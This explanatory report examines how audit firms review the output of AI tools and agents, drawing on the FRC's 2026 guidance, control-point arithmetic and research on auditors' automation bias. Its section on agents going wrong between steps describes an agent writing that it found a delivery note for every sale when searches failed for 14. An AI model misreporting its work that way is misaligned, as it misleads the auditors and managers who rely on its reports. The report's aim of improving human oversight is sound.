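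The rules on investigating flagged items do not set a sample size for the items that a tool does not flag. An auditor must rely on the general requirement to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence for those items. Even if the manufacturer's auditors investigated every flagged sale as the amendments require, they would still have to show separately that they had enough evidence about the other £470 million of sales.

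## Testing: control points and the review of AI output

Once a tool is running on an audit, people can catch its mistakes by reviewing the finished output, or by making an agent stop part-way and checking what it has done so far. The FRC gives the fullest public account of both methods in its guidance of March 2026. The guidance is mainly for the central teams that build AI tools and the methods around them, and a working group that includes eight audit firms helped to develop it, according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and as a record of good practice, not a response to poor audits.

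### Three ways a tool can harm an audit

The most obvious risk is deficient output, where the tool produces something wrong. The FRC names five faults in the output of language models: invented information (hallucination), important omissions, distorted meaning, poor reasoning and contradictions. A fault can come from the model, another component such as a document scanner, or the instructions and data that people supply.

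Misuse of output happens when a tool's output is right but a person draws the wrong conclusion from it. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and does no other work on them. The auditor could then miss an obligation elsewhere in a contract, such as cleaning up a site, for which the company should have set money aside.

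A non-compliant methodology is the firm's own mistake. The firm's manual may allow an approach that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. The FRC points out that AI can examine every item in a population but may provide less conclusive evidence about each one than a traditional test. Suppose a manual lets the wholesaler's auditors replace their delivery-note tests with a tool that scores how normal each of the 40,000 sales looks. Even accurate scores would not be evidence that any goods left the warehouse.

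Comparing AI output with its sources can only reveal problems in the output. The lease summary was accurate, so someone would have to question the auditor's conclusion instead. In the delivery-note case, everyone on the engagement followed the manual, and the firm is better placed than the team to find the mistake. The FRC suggests that methodology and technology specialists work together, and that certification may include checking the methodology against the standards.

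### How much confidence is enough

The FRC groups the remedies for deficient output into four kinds: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. A firm decides how much confidence in the output a particular use needs, which the FRC calls "appropriate confidence", and combines the remedies to reach it. The FRC does not prescribe a fixed amount of any remedy.

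Firms most often asked the FRC how much review was appropriate and how accurate a tool had to be, according to *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, the software supplier DataSnipper's account of a talk by Ramana McConnon, the regulator's head of assurance technology. McConnon gave no number for either, because each depends on the other.

Suppose a tool gets 10% of items wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes. Then 1% of items stay wrong. If the tool gets 2% wrong, reviewers need to catch only half of the mistakes for the same result. But a firm can measure a tool's error rate before release much more easily than the share of mistakes its reviewers catch. To measure that share, it would have to plant errors in the output they review, which the FRC does not suggest.

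The FRC also accepts a less accurate tool if it would make the audit as a whole safer. An auditor may read 60 contracts out of 400 almost perfectly, but nobody reads the other 340. A tool that reads all 400 with a 3% error rate misreads about 12, which may be the smaller risk. This argument is reasonable, although a person might notice something the tool wasn't set up to look for.

### Summarising board minutes

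Auditors read board minutes to learn about a company and spot risks. In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a tool divides the minutes into sections and gives each a fixed reference. A language model summarises each meeting, looks for themes that emerge only over the whole period, and then combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter when in doubt and to cite a section for everything in the summary. The citations make the model less likely to invent things and let the auditor go straight to the source.

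The auditor must read the minutes and look more closely at the cited sections where the summary conflicts with what the team knew or affects its assessment of risk. Citations alone would not be enough because they lead only to what the summary includes. The auditor can use them to check a lawsuit that the summary mentions, but an auditor who hasn't read the minutes is unlikely to notice one that the model left out.

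The tool may therefore save little reading time. Its main benefits are that it directs the auditor's attention to the most relevant parts and may pick up something the auditor would have missed. The hypothetical firm also warns its staff not to treat the summary as a full account of the company's year, since they might then skip other risk assessment work.

### Choosing contracts to test

The contracts example, in which a tool selects the contracts that people will test, has more places to go wrong. The FRC describes a workflow along these lines:

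1. The tool divides each contract into sections with fixed references.
2. A language model extracts the passages that a prewritten instruction tells it to look for.
3. The tool records plain warning signs, such as a refund clause, a bonus or an unusually long term, as present or absent.
4. The model evaluates the passages that need interpretation, with a separate instruction for each question. One question is whether the customer gains control of the goods or service gradually. Another is whether the company can safely count an uncertain part of the price as revenue.
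5. An ordinary calculation turns these findings into a risk score for each contract.
6. The contracts that score above a threshold form the sample, and the auditor can see which warning signs each one showed.

The auditor then tests the selected contracts, guided partly by those signs. The FRC lists four failures that could spoil the selection. The instruction may name the wrong passages, the model may fail to extract the right ones, the model may misjudge what they mean, or the weights and threshold may be wrong. Audit and accounting specialists therefore help write the instructions and set the weights. The firm separates extraction from evaluation so that the model does one job at a time, and it tests each instruction as well as the whole tool.

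A single error by the model can keep a contract from being tested. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a refund clause scores 3 points, a long term scores 2, an unclear delivery arrangement scores 2, and the threshold for testing is 6. A contract with all three scores 7, so an auditor tests it. If the model overlooks the refund clause, the score falls to 4 and no one tests the contract, so the omission is seldom noticed. False alarms are easier to find. If the model reports a refund clause that does not exist and pushes an ordinary contract over the threshold, the auditor opens the contract, follows the reference and finds no such clause.

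The hypothetical firm's safeguards give only partial protection against omissions. The tool refers doubtful passages to the auditor, but it won't refer a clause that the model overlooked. The auditor's check of the selection as a whole may catch such omissions. For example, if the sales director has been promoting a new refund offer and none of the selected contracts has a refund clause, the tool has probably missed something.

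The firm sets the threshold by working out how good the tool must be at finding risky contracts, given the assurance the firm needs about revenue and how much of it other tests provide. The FRC gives no figures for this, so two competent firms could set different thresholds after seeing the same test results.

Nobody reviews the classification contract by contract, so the FRC treats the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in use. It may not be a good proxy for a client whose documents differ from those in the test, as with the depot's unsigned delivery notes.

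### How an agent goes wrong between steps

People designed the contract tool's whole workflow in advance. An agent with more freedom relies on what the FRC calls an orchestrator, a language model that interprets the goal, plans the work, combines the results and manages any repeated steps. The orchestrator's mistakes can affect everything that follows. For example, a manager might tell an agent to check that the wholesaler's December sales are genuine and belong in this year's accounts.

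The agent may misread the goal. If it leaves out the question of which year the sales belong in, it will look for proof that each sale happened and never compare the dates. It may also plan the work poorly, for example by matching each sale only to an invoice that the wholesaler produced. An employee who invented a sale could have produced the invoice too, so matching every sale to an invoice would not show that customers received anything.

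The agent can also fail when it combines results. If the search for delivery notes failed for 14 sales, the agent may still write that it found a note for every sale, in the same confident tone as the rest of the working paper. The FRC describes this as inventing a conclusion and attributing it to a component that never reached it.

On a long task, the agent may also drift from its instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may shorten the instruction several times to make room. "A signed delivery note dated by 31 December" could become "a delivery note dated by 31 December" and later "a delivery note". The agent would then accept unsigned notes from January.

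Some errors arise between components that each work as designed. One component may write the date of a sale, 1 December, as 01/12, and the next may read it as 12 January, which puts the sale in the wrong year. The FRC also warns that small errors can grow as components process each other's results, and that information can lose its meaning after several rounds.

To reduce these risks, the FRC suggests that designers require the system to record the goal and the main intermediate results, and add a step that tests the final output against the original goal. The record also helps managers, who can spot a missing question about dates more easily in the agent's own version of the task than in the finished working paper.

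### Where to put a control point

An agent can pause for human review when a result is ready, before an action, or after a set amount of time or activity. The FRC leaves the choice to professional judgement but warns that errors missed early can multiply and the whole workflow may need repeating. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. In its proposed system, a programmer corrects the AI-written description of a change before other agents use it to review the code.

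An example with invented numbers shows the effect of position. An agent performs ten independent steps, each 98% reliable. All ten are right in about 82% of runs (0.98^10), so about 18% contain an error. A manager who reviews the finished working paper catches 80% of the errors from the last five steps but only 30% of those from the first five, because the later work was built on those early errors and looks consistent with them.

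Of 1,000 runs, about 96 have an error in the first five steps and about 96 have one in the last five, including 9 runs with both. The manager misses 70% of the early errors (67) and 20% of the late ones (19), so 85 runs still contain an error after allowing for the overlap. If someone also checks the work after step five and catches 80% of the early errors, 19 of those remain and the total falls to 38.

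| Arrangement | Runs in 1,000 that keep an error |
|---|---|
| No review | 183 |
| Final review only | 85 (8.5%) |
| Check after step two, then final review | 67 (6.7%) |
| Check after step five, then final review | 38 (3.8%) |
| Final review only, if it catches 80% of early errors too | 38 (3.8%) |

The calculation treats the errors in one stretch of steps as a single problem that a person either finds or misses. It also assumes the final review catches none of the errors that the earlier check missed. If the final review had a 30% chance of catching them, the check after step five would cut the figure to 3.2% instead of 3.8%.

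A check after step two helps less because it comes before the errors in steps three to five, which the final review is also bad at finding. If the final review were as good at catching early errors as late ones, an extra check would add little. It would make no difference under these assumptions, and would reduce 3.8% to 2.3% if the final review had an independent 80% chance of catching whatever the check missed. A control point is therefore most useful after the steps whose errors are hardest to find later. For the wholesaler's December sales, a good place would be just before the agent combines its results, when a manager can compare the goal, the plan and the documents with the original instruction.

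*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people may review less well if they get too many approval requests or have too little time for each. It combines fixed checkpoints with reviews that the agent requests when it is uncertain and reviews that can be triggered by unusual behaviour or rising costs. An audit still needs some fixed checkpoints because an agent that has misread its goal may show no uncertainty.

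A control point can also introduce a mistake. The FRC notes that the output may be deficient if the person who decides how the agent continues does not understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias. The 80% in the calculation depends on the reviewer being competent and having enough time.

### Every item, a sample, exceptions or a second AI

Firms also have to decide how much of a tool's output people will review. The manufacturer with annual sales of £500 million might have 400 sales contracts, and a tool might extract the delivery terms that determine when each sale counts as revenue. An auditor rereads 60 randomly chosen contracts and finds that the tool extracted the terms correctly from all of them.

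This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 4.9% of the extractions were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes (0.951 to the power of 60). At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out an error rate much above 5%, but there could still be about 19 wrong extractions among the 340 contracts that nobody reread. A more exact formula that accounts for the sample being 15% of the whole gives 18.

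At an average of £1.25 million each, 19 contracts would account for about £24 million of sales, nearly five times the manufacturer's materiality of £5 million. Most of those sales would probably be in the right year, so the misstatement could be far smaller, but the auditor could not confirm that from the sample. To rule out eight or more wrong extractions, or 2%, the auditor would have to reread about 125 contracts and find no errors.

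A random sample can also miss a cluster of errors. If the tool misreads the same unusual clause in 12 contracts, there is about a 14% chance that the sample includes none of them. An auditor who knows about the clause should add some of those contracts to the review.

The table compares the sample with other methods. Its figures are based on the assumptions that rereading a contract takes 15 minutes, that the tool refers 20 contracts for review as doubtful, and that a second AI gives a different answer from the first on 30 contracts.

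| What a person reads | Hours | What this finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract | 100 | Most kinds of extraction error | Errors that a tired reader overlooks |
| A random sample of 60 | 15 | A high error rate | A low error rate, or a cluster |
| The 20 exceptions | 5 | Errors in cases that the tool marks as doubtful | Confident errors |
| The 30 disagreements with a second AI | 7.5 | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |

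Reading everything makes the most sense when there are few items or each is very important, such as the manufacturer's ten largest contracts. Reading only the exceptions takes the least work, but someone also needs to check a sample of the rest, as with the partner who looked at only 120 sales.

Review by a second AI is the most tempting option because it covers every item at little cost. The FRC says that another model may have different abilities and biases, so it may find issues the first one missed. Even the same model can usefully review its earlier output if its new instruction has different priorities. The findings can lead to a better draft or help the system decide whether to accept the output, reject it or refer it to a person.

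How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model misreads 20 of the 400 contracts, and the second catches 90% of the mistakes it does not share. If it shares none, 2 errors remain. If both models misread 10 of the contracts in the same way, 11 errors remain, and the models' agreement makes the 10 shared misreadings look more reliable than they are. Two models with similar training could easily misunderstand an unusual clause in the same way.

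Who should review AI output also depends on the type of question. *VALG* (2026) describes an AI system for research on machine learning theory. Human experts make the open-ended choices about what to study, and separate AI reviewers check the proofs, for which the target and the criteria are already fixed. On an audit, a second AI could check whether a delivery date matches the contract. A person should decide whether management's explanation for a late delivery is convincing, because that question has no fixed criteria.

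For the manufacturer, the best use of time is probably to have a second AI check all 400 contracts and a person read the contracts on which the two AIs disagree, the largest contracts, and a random sample of the rest. The sample alone would still not rule out an error rate near 5%, but agreement between two sufficiently different models would be some reason to expect a lower rate.

### Actions that need approval first

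Later review can't undo a message that has already reached somebody outside the firm. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between approving an action beforehand, reviewing its results, and letting the agent run freely until a risk signal makes it stop. The FRC suggests rules for when an agent needs human authorisation, but does not list which actions need it.

General advice on building agents can be too permissive for audits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets an agent search and calculate freely but requires approval before it deletes data or sends money. The agent can send email without approval, but it notifies the user, who can undo the action. In an audit, a request to the finance director could therefore go out before anyone had considered what it revealed.

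An agent should therefore wait for approval before it contacts the client, its banks or its customers about audit evidence. If an agent takes a bank's email address from the client's files, a dishonest employee could arrange to receive the request and send a false reply. The person who approves the request needs to check both its wording and, against an independent source, the address.

Messages that pass on what an agent has learned need particular care. For example, an agent that noticed falling margins at one of the wholesaler's depots might add a suggestion about prices to a routine request for documents. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the regulator warned in November guidance that sharing such insights can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence. The guidance does not ban the use of AI.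 According to DataSnipper, McConnon had earlier asked whether passing on commercially valuable insights could become a service separate from the audit.

A person should also approve any action that changes the audit or the client's records, such as raising the £50 limit below which an agent may pass a sale, dropping an item from a sample, or writing to the client's accounting system. An agent can read a copy of the ledger, recalculate a total or draft a letter without approval because nobody outside the team sees the result and the team can discard it.

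*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends presenting similar approval requests together. Instead of being interrupted for each of 200 letters to customers, a manager could approve them as one list after checking the wording and the source of the addresses. The book also suggests that designers consider removing approval for types of action that users always approve. That would be a mistake for messages to clients and banks, because a manager who approves every message may simply have stopped reading them.

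In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, told banks and other financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The Board also dropped its draft advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Audit firms could use such triggers too, although the guidance is not written for them.

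### What critics say about the guidance

The most detailed criticism comes from people who broadly welcomed the guidance. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, praised the guidance's three categories of risk but was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". He worried that the bias could harm professional judgement in the long term. The FRC mentions it on at least five pages, but mostly in a few words, and leaves firms to work out how to avoid it. Clark's complaint is fair in substance, especially as the FRC lets firms accept less accurate tools when people will review the output thoroughly.

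Clark also wanted more on suppliers, because most AI in audits comes as a feature of an existing product rather than as a separate tool. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, thought the guidance said too little about smaller firms, which lack teams of technology and methodology specialists. McConnon has partly conceded this. According to DataSnipper, the FRC now considers its original focus on people who develop tools too narrow, since most firms buy their tools. The FRC had always intended to cover implementation too, but the wording did not make this clear.

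This gap matters because a firm that buys a tool is still responsible for it. "You can't blame it on the box," said Mark Babington of the FRC (Scottish Financial News, *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*). In the Netherlands, where auditors have had no comparable guidelines, observers already see a growing gap between firms that can afford to develop AI and those that can't (Accountancy Vanmorgen, *Britse toezichthouder*, 2026).

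Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, a director at the audit firm RSM UK who sat on the FRC's working group, told ICAEW that some people found the text quite dense, and he has advised frontline auditors to concentrate on its two examples. Neither example covers an agent that plans its own work. The minutes tool cannot do so, and the contracts tool follows a workflow that people designed. The FRC explains the risks of an orchestrator in general terms, but gives no worked example of an audit test that shows where an orchestrator with more freedom should stop.

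*Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), from Kingsley Napley, a law firm that advises accountants under investigation, calls the guidance's remedies a useful checklist and advises firms to review whether their practices match them. In ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, Julie Matheson and Ian Ko of the same firm go further and recommend treating alignment with the guidance as a compliance priority. This advice is cautious, but the guidance leaves almost every quantity to professional judgement, so a firm can adopt all four kinds of remedy and still do too little of each.

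McConnon has said the FRC may issue guidance on how to evaluate AI output that has no simple right answer, and that it is working on more examples. The FRC also planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026. McConnon expects the amount of human review could be very different within a few years, which makes it more important for firms to find out what their reviewers catch before they cut back on review.

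## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The example about control points assumed that a manager catches 80% of the errors in an agent's last few steps. No published study appears to have measured the true rate by counting the AI errors that auditors catch and miss on live audits. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give auditors an imaginary case and vary one detail, such as whether a piece of evidence came from a person or an AI system. These experiments have found that auditors sometimes accept a machine's work too readily and sometimes give it too little weight when it is right.

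### Dismissing an AI that is right

The earlier evidence was that auditors trusted AI too little. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence against a client's estimate when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

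An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior associates at Big Four firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge at a bank that seemed to have set aside too little for bad loans. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank's earnings were $28 million too high, because management had valued the property behind the loans using only the two most favourable of three price indices. All participants saw the same evidence, but some read that the firm's specialists had produced it and others that an AI system had.

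When the bank had used detailed market data and a uniform method, auditors who heard from the human specialists proposed an average correction of $19.8 million, while those who heard from the AI proposed $11.2 million, or 43% less. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditors gave the AI less weight than the specialists mainly when management's method looked rigorous.

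The contrast between the two kinds of bank is less certain than it appears from these averages. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered a basic fact about the case, and the contrast was not statistically significant when they included those people. Only 4% of the participants had ever worked with AI on an audit, so their unfamiliarity with it may partly explain the result.

Later work suggests that this aversion depends on circumstances. Commerford and Holman (2022) argued in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that auditors use the source of evidence as a shortcut, particularly when they think less hard about the evidence itself. *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025) links the aversion to auditors' confidence in their own skills. In the first of its two experiments, some auditors wrote about their strongest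 professional skills and others about their weakest (Gies College of Business, 2026). All then received advice from a specialist who had relied more or less heavily on AI.

In an experiment the researchers described for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received advice from a specialist who always reached the same conclusion. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice when it relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strengths did neither. In the second experiment, auditors who had thought about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did. Since a brief writing exercise can change how auditors treat such advice, algorithm aversion is probably not a fixed trait of auditors.

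Auditors may also neglect a warning from a tool that somebody else built. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners, whose data analysis showed a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. Of those told they had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or to management. Only 26% of those told they had inherited it said more work was needed. That figure rose to 34% when a memo explained how a colleague had developed the analysis.

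The tool in this experiment was not necessarily AI, but the result matters for AI because most auditors get their tools from a central team. A second reviewer would help only partly. If two people each had an independent 26% chance of following up the warning, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one of them did, still below the 54% for a single auditor who had developed the analysis.

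### Accepting an AI that is wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when an auditor accepts an agent's false statement that a delivery note is signed. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work done by an automated tool than of the same work done by a member of the audit team. This is roughly the reverse of algorithm aversion, which was also reported among auditors in 2022. Peters also tested whether the lapse in vigilance carried over to the auditors' next task, and found no evidence that it did.

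*Bias in the Loop* (2025) is the experiment closest to checking AI extractions, though its participants were not auditors. The 2,784 participants, far more than in any of the audit experiments, saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and had to accept or flag the values that an AI had extracted. This was much the same job as that of the junior who approved 3,000 invoice readings. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the same experiment, adds that people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort.

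Experienced professionals can miss AI errors even in work they do routinely. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, telling some that a person had awarded it and others that an AI had. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that the more than 1,300 teachers in the study were less likely to correct a mark that was too harsh if it was labelled as the AI's.

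### When each mistake is likely

These results are easier to reconcile in light of what participants would have had to do next. In each experiment, many people chose the answer that let them finish sooner. In the bank experiment, accepting the AI's evidence meant telling a confident management team that its profit was too high. In the fraud experiment, following up the warning meant more work and an awkward conversation. In the emissions experiment, accepting the AI's value was often easier than correcting it.

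If that is the reason, the same auditor could dismiss an AI's warning about one balance and accept its all-clear on another. At the wholesaler, an auditor might trust the agent too much on the 39,880 sales it passed. On the 120 it referred, a tired auditor might trust it too little and accept the client's first explanation for each sale. No experiment has tested this idea directly, and the researchers offer other explanations, such as a weaker sense of ownership over an inherited test. The teachers' behaviour also doesn't fit the idea well, because correcting a mark took the same effort whichever label it carried.

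Uncertainty also affects which AI people trust. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) describes two experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford on the value of a patent, one with experienced auditors and one with business graduates standing in for company managers. The more uncertain the value was, the more participants preferred an algorithm that learns from new data to a fixed one. Both options were algorithms, so this does not contradict the finding that auditors preferred a human specialist to an AI. But a learning algorithm is usually harder to inspect, and auditors preferred it most strongly when they were least able to check its answer independently.

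Official advice has focused on the risk of auditors trusting technology too much. ISA 220 names automation bias, and the IAASB's *Addressing Risk of Overreliance on Technology* (2025) answers frequently asked questions about overreliance on the auditor's own tools and on information from the client's systems. It does not change the auditing standards. A general instruction to be more sceptical of AI could reduce automation bias, but it could also give auditors an excuse to ignore a correct warning. It would probably be better to tell them to check the underlying documents whether or not the AI reports a problem.

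### Evidence from bookkeeping

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) provides field evidence on bookkeeping by accountants whose software uses generative AI. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms, and reports large productivity gains among users, including a 55% increase in weekly client support.

A confidence score is the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, but junior staff were more likely to accept answers even when the system had marked them as uncertain, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. CFO Dive reports that less experienced accountants also sometimes underused good suggestions. Confidence scores therefore seem to help most when users already know enough to act on them.

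Firms chose whether to adopt the software, so the firms that gained may already have been better run. Choi and Xie planned a controlled experiment with about 300 accountants partly to deal with this problem. The survey has a similar limit because almost all the respondents used the software of the company that worked with the researchers, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post.

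The findings apply only partly to audits. A bookkeeper who puts a payment in the wrong category often finds out when the bank balance does not match the records or the client complains. After hundreds of similar payments, the bookkeeper learns where the software tends to go wrong. An auditor who wrongly accepts an estimate may never learn of the mistake, because feedback on estimates is slow. The bookkeeper's client also usually wants the records to be right, while an auditor has to consider that the client may have forged a document the AI read correctly. The study is most useful for routine audit work such as matching invoices, and least useful for fraud and estimates.

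### What makes people check more carefully

Explanations from an AI can worsen overreliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. If an agent says that a contract allows refunds and points to clause 14, an auditor can check the clause in a minute. A page of fluent reasoning about why a bad-debt provision is reasonable takes much longer to check and may just make the conclusion sound more convincing.

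Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance. For the wholesaler's bad debts, a manager could write down a plausible range before opening the agent's estimate. This uses up some of the time the agent saves, so it is best suited to a few important judgements. Peters found that putting auditors in a mindset of arguing against claims weakened the effect of automation on their scepticism. It is unclear whether that mindset would also make them argue with an AI's correct warnings.

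An interface can slow people down by drawing their attention to possible errors in AI-written text. In an experiment described by Fortune (2024), a moderate amount of this friction seemed to give the best balance between accuracy and speed.

The audit profession relies on accountability more than the evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors. But in *Bias in the Loop*, financial incentives had no consistent effect on performance.

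What a reviewer's superior wants also matters. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which a supervisor complained that auditors had been too sensitive to signs that an asset had lost value. Auditors then believed more strongly that the supervisor would reward a conclusion that suited the client if a more sophisticated tool was available. When the supervisor complained that auditors had not been sensitive enough, the tool's sophistication made no difference. Answering to a partner who is known to dislike delays could therefore weaken a junior's review.

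### A failed review outside auditing

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia faced widespread criticism over a report for the Australian government. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, says the report was meant to help the government crack down on welfare. A government statement quoted in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* called the work an "independent assurance review", but it was not an audit of financial statements. The report cited studies that did not exist, misquoted a judge and included a false reference to a court decision. Deloitte published a corrected version, in which it disclosed using a large language model to help produce the report.

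*AI Slop Is Coming for the Workplace* (Thorbecke, 2025) puts the value of Deloitte's contract at A$440,000, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment. CFO Dive credits Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, with finding the errors. The government said the substance of the review was unchanged. Even so, looking up each reference, which takes patience more than judgement, would have revealed the false ones.

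Deloitte does not appear to have explained who reviewed the report or what they checked. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* says firms almost certainly review such material before publishing it, but argues that ordinary reviews are failing to catch AI's mistakes. One reason may be that reviewers learned their habits on human work. A junior may miscopy a page number but seldom invents a study, so an experienced reviewer could reasonably skim the references. Skimming is dangerous when a language model wrote the draft, because the model may have invented the studies it cites.

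Other firms have had similar trouble with their publications. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on customer experience were accurate. ThePrint reports that EY Canada and PwC's Middle East firm also withdrew or corrected material. None of these publications was an audit, and audit working papers go through more formal review. It is also unclear from known failures how many false references reviewers caught before publication. But working papers are confidential, so no outside researcher could find false references in them the way Rudge did in a published report.

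### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer must first be able to recognise a wrong answer. Donny Shimamoto, who runs an accounting technology consultancy, said in the second part of Accounting Today's *False info, real problems* that using an unqualified reviewer is an ethical failure, like asking a tax partner to review an audit. The bookkeeping study partly supports him, since seniors made better use of the AI's warnings than juniors did. A competent reviewer knows the audit area, the client and how the tool tends to fail.

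Having enough time to check is just as important. A practitioner in the first part of Accounting Today's *False info, real problems* said that stressed staff with deadlines don't have time to check every reference. The partner who signed the wholesaler's receivables section did so after ten minutes. If the agent's forty pages contained 120 factual statements and each took 90 seconds to check, a full review would take three hours. Ten minutes would be enough to check six, so a firm that allows only ten minutes has in effect decided to rely on the agent for the other 114.

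As in the FRC's example of board minutes, the reviewer also needs the source documents. Forvis Mazars has unusually specific rules on this. Denny Ard, its national director of innovation, told Accounting Today that reviewers must compare AI output with the source material and confirm that it omits no important facts or exceptions. They must then compare it with the rest of the audit file and the client's known risks. These checks are much better than reading a working paper to see whether it sounds reasonable. However, Ard was describing policy, and he accepts that reviewers will sometimes miss things.

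Finally, a reviewer who finds a problem must be free to reject the output and have the work redone. As with the partner's right to refuse a tool, that freedom means little if nobody has time to do the work another way. In comments to Accounting Today, Wenzel Reyes of the software company MindBridge also asked whether the reviewer is independent of the work. A reviewer who wrote the agent's instructions has an obvious reason to be comfortable with its results.

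Even if the auditor acts on a correct AI finding, the client may resist it. *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* reports that managers recorded larger corrections to an estimate when the auditor used AI, but only if their own company used AI too. The experiment involved 115 financial executives and the value of a patent, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. Auditors may therefore need to explain the evidence in a way that doesn't depend on the client trusting the tool.

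IT Brief UK's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a Caseware-sponsored survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals. In it, 64% said validation should always be required when AI informs the judgements behind audit conclusions. The survey did not measure how carefully anyone checks.

Researchers rarely observe auditors at work. Chai, Nicholson and Salijeni combined fieldwork at a mid-tier UK accounting firm with 22 interviews. They found that staff used ChatGPT as a sparring partner, but also that AI was encroaching on human judgement. The study describes how staff use the tool but does not count the errors they catch.

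### Juniors who have never done the tests

Competent reviewers may become scarcer as AI agents take over routine tests. Juniors have traditionally learned what a suspicious invoice looks like by checking hundreds of ordinary ones. Holmstrom and Peters note in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that auditors develop judgement on the job, starting with early-career tasks that are especially likely to be automated. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that automation bias among experts is somewhat limited because they keep the skills to detect errors. Today's managers learned those skills before AI agents existed, but in ten years many managers will not have.

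CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. This is encouraging for risk assessment, but the experiment compared how many relevant risks people found, not how many AI mistakes they noticed. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent work in which people who received fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

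A stronger reply is that training and simulation can replace the lost experience. Much routine testing is repetitive, and a junior might check invoices for months without seeing a serious error. A firm could plant fifty errors in a simulated audit and tell the trainee the same afternoon which ones they missed, feedback that real audits rarely provide. The firm would also learn roughly what share of AI errors its reviewers catch.

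A training simulation contains only the errors its designers thought of. It can't easily reproduce a warehouse manager who becomes evasive when asked about a missing delivery note. Skills also fade without use, as the Air France case suggests, so one course in the first year would not be enough. Training can probably replace much of the repetition in junior work, but less of the contact with clients and their messy records.

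Nobody has yet shown how well such training works for auditors who review AI. Holmstrom and Peters proposed experiments in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. They expected AI use to lower auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement on a later task, but the proposal contains no results. Peters earlier found no carry-over to the next task, which is mildly reassuring, but a single session cannot show what happens over several years.

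Until there is better evidence, firms could keep some of the work manual. At the wholesaler, a junior might match the first 200 delivery notes by hand before seeing the agent's results for the same notes. At three minutes each, this would take ten hours. The junior would learn what the documents normally look like, and the manager would learn how often the agent's results differ from the junior's and which were right.

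## Final review, records and whether outsiders can check

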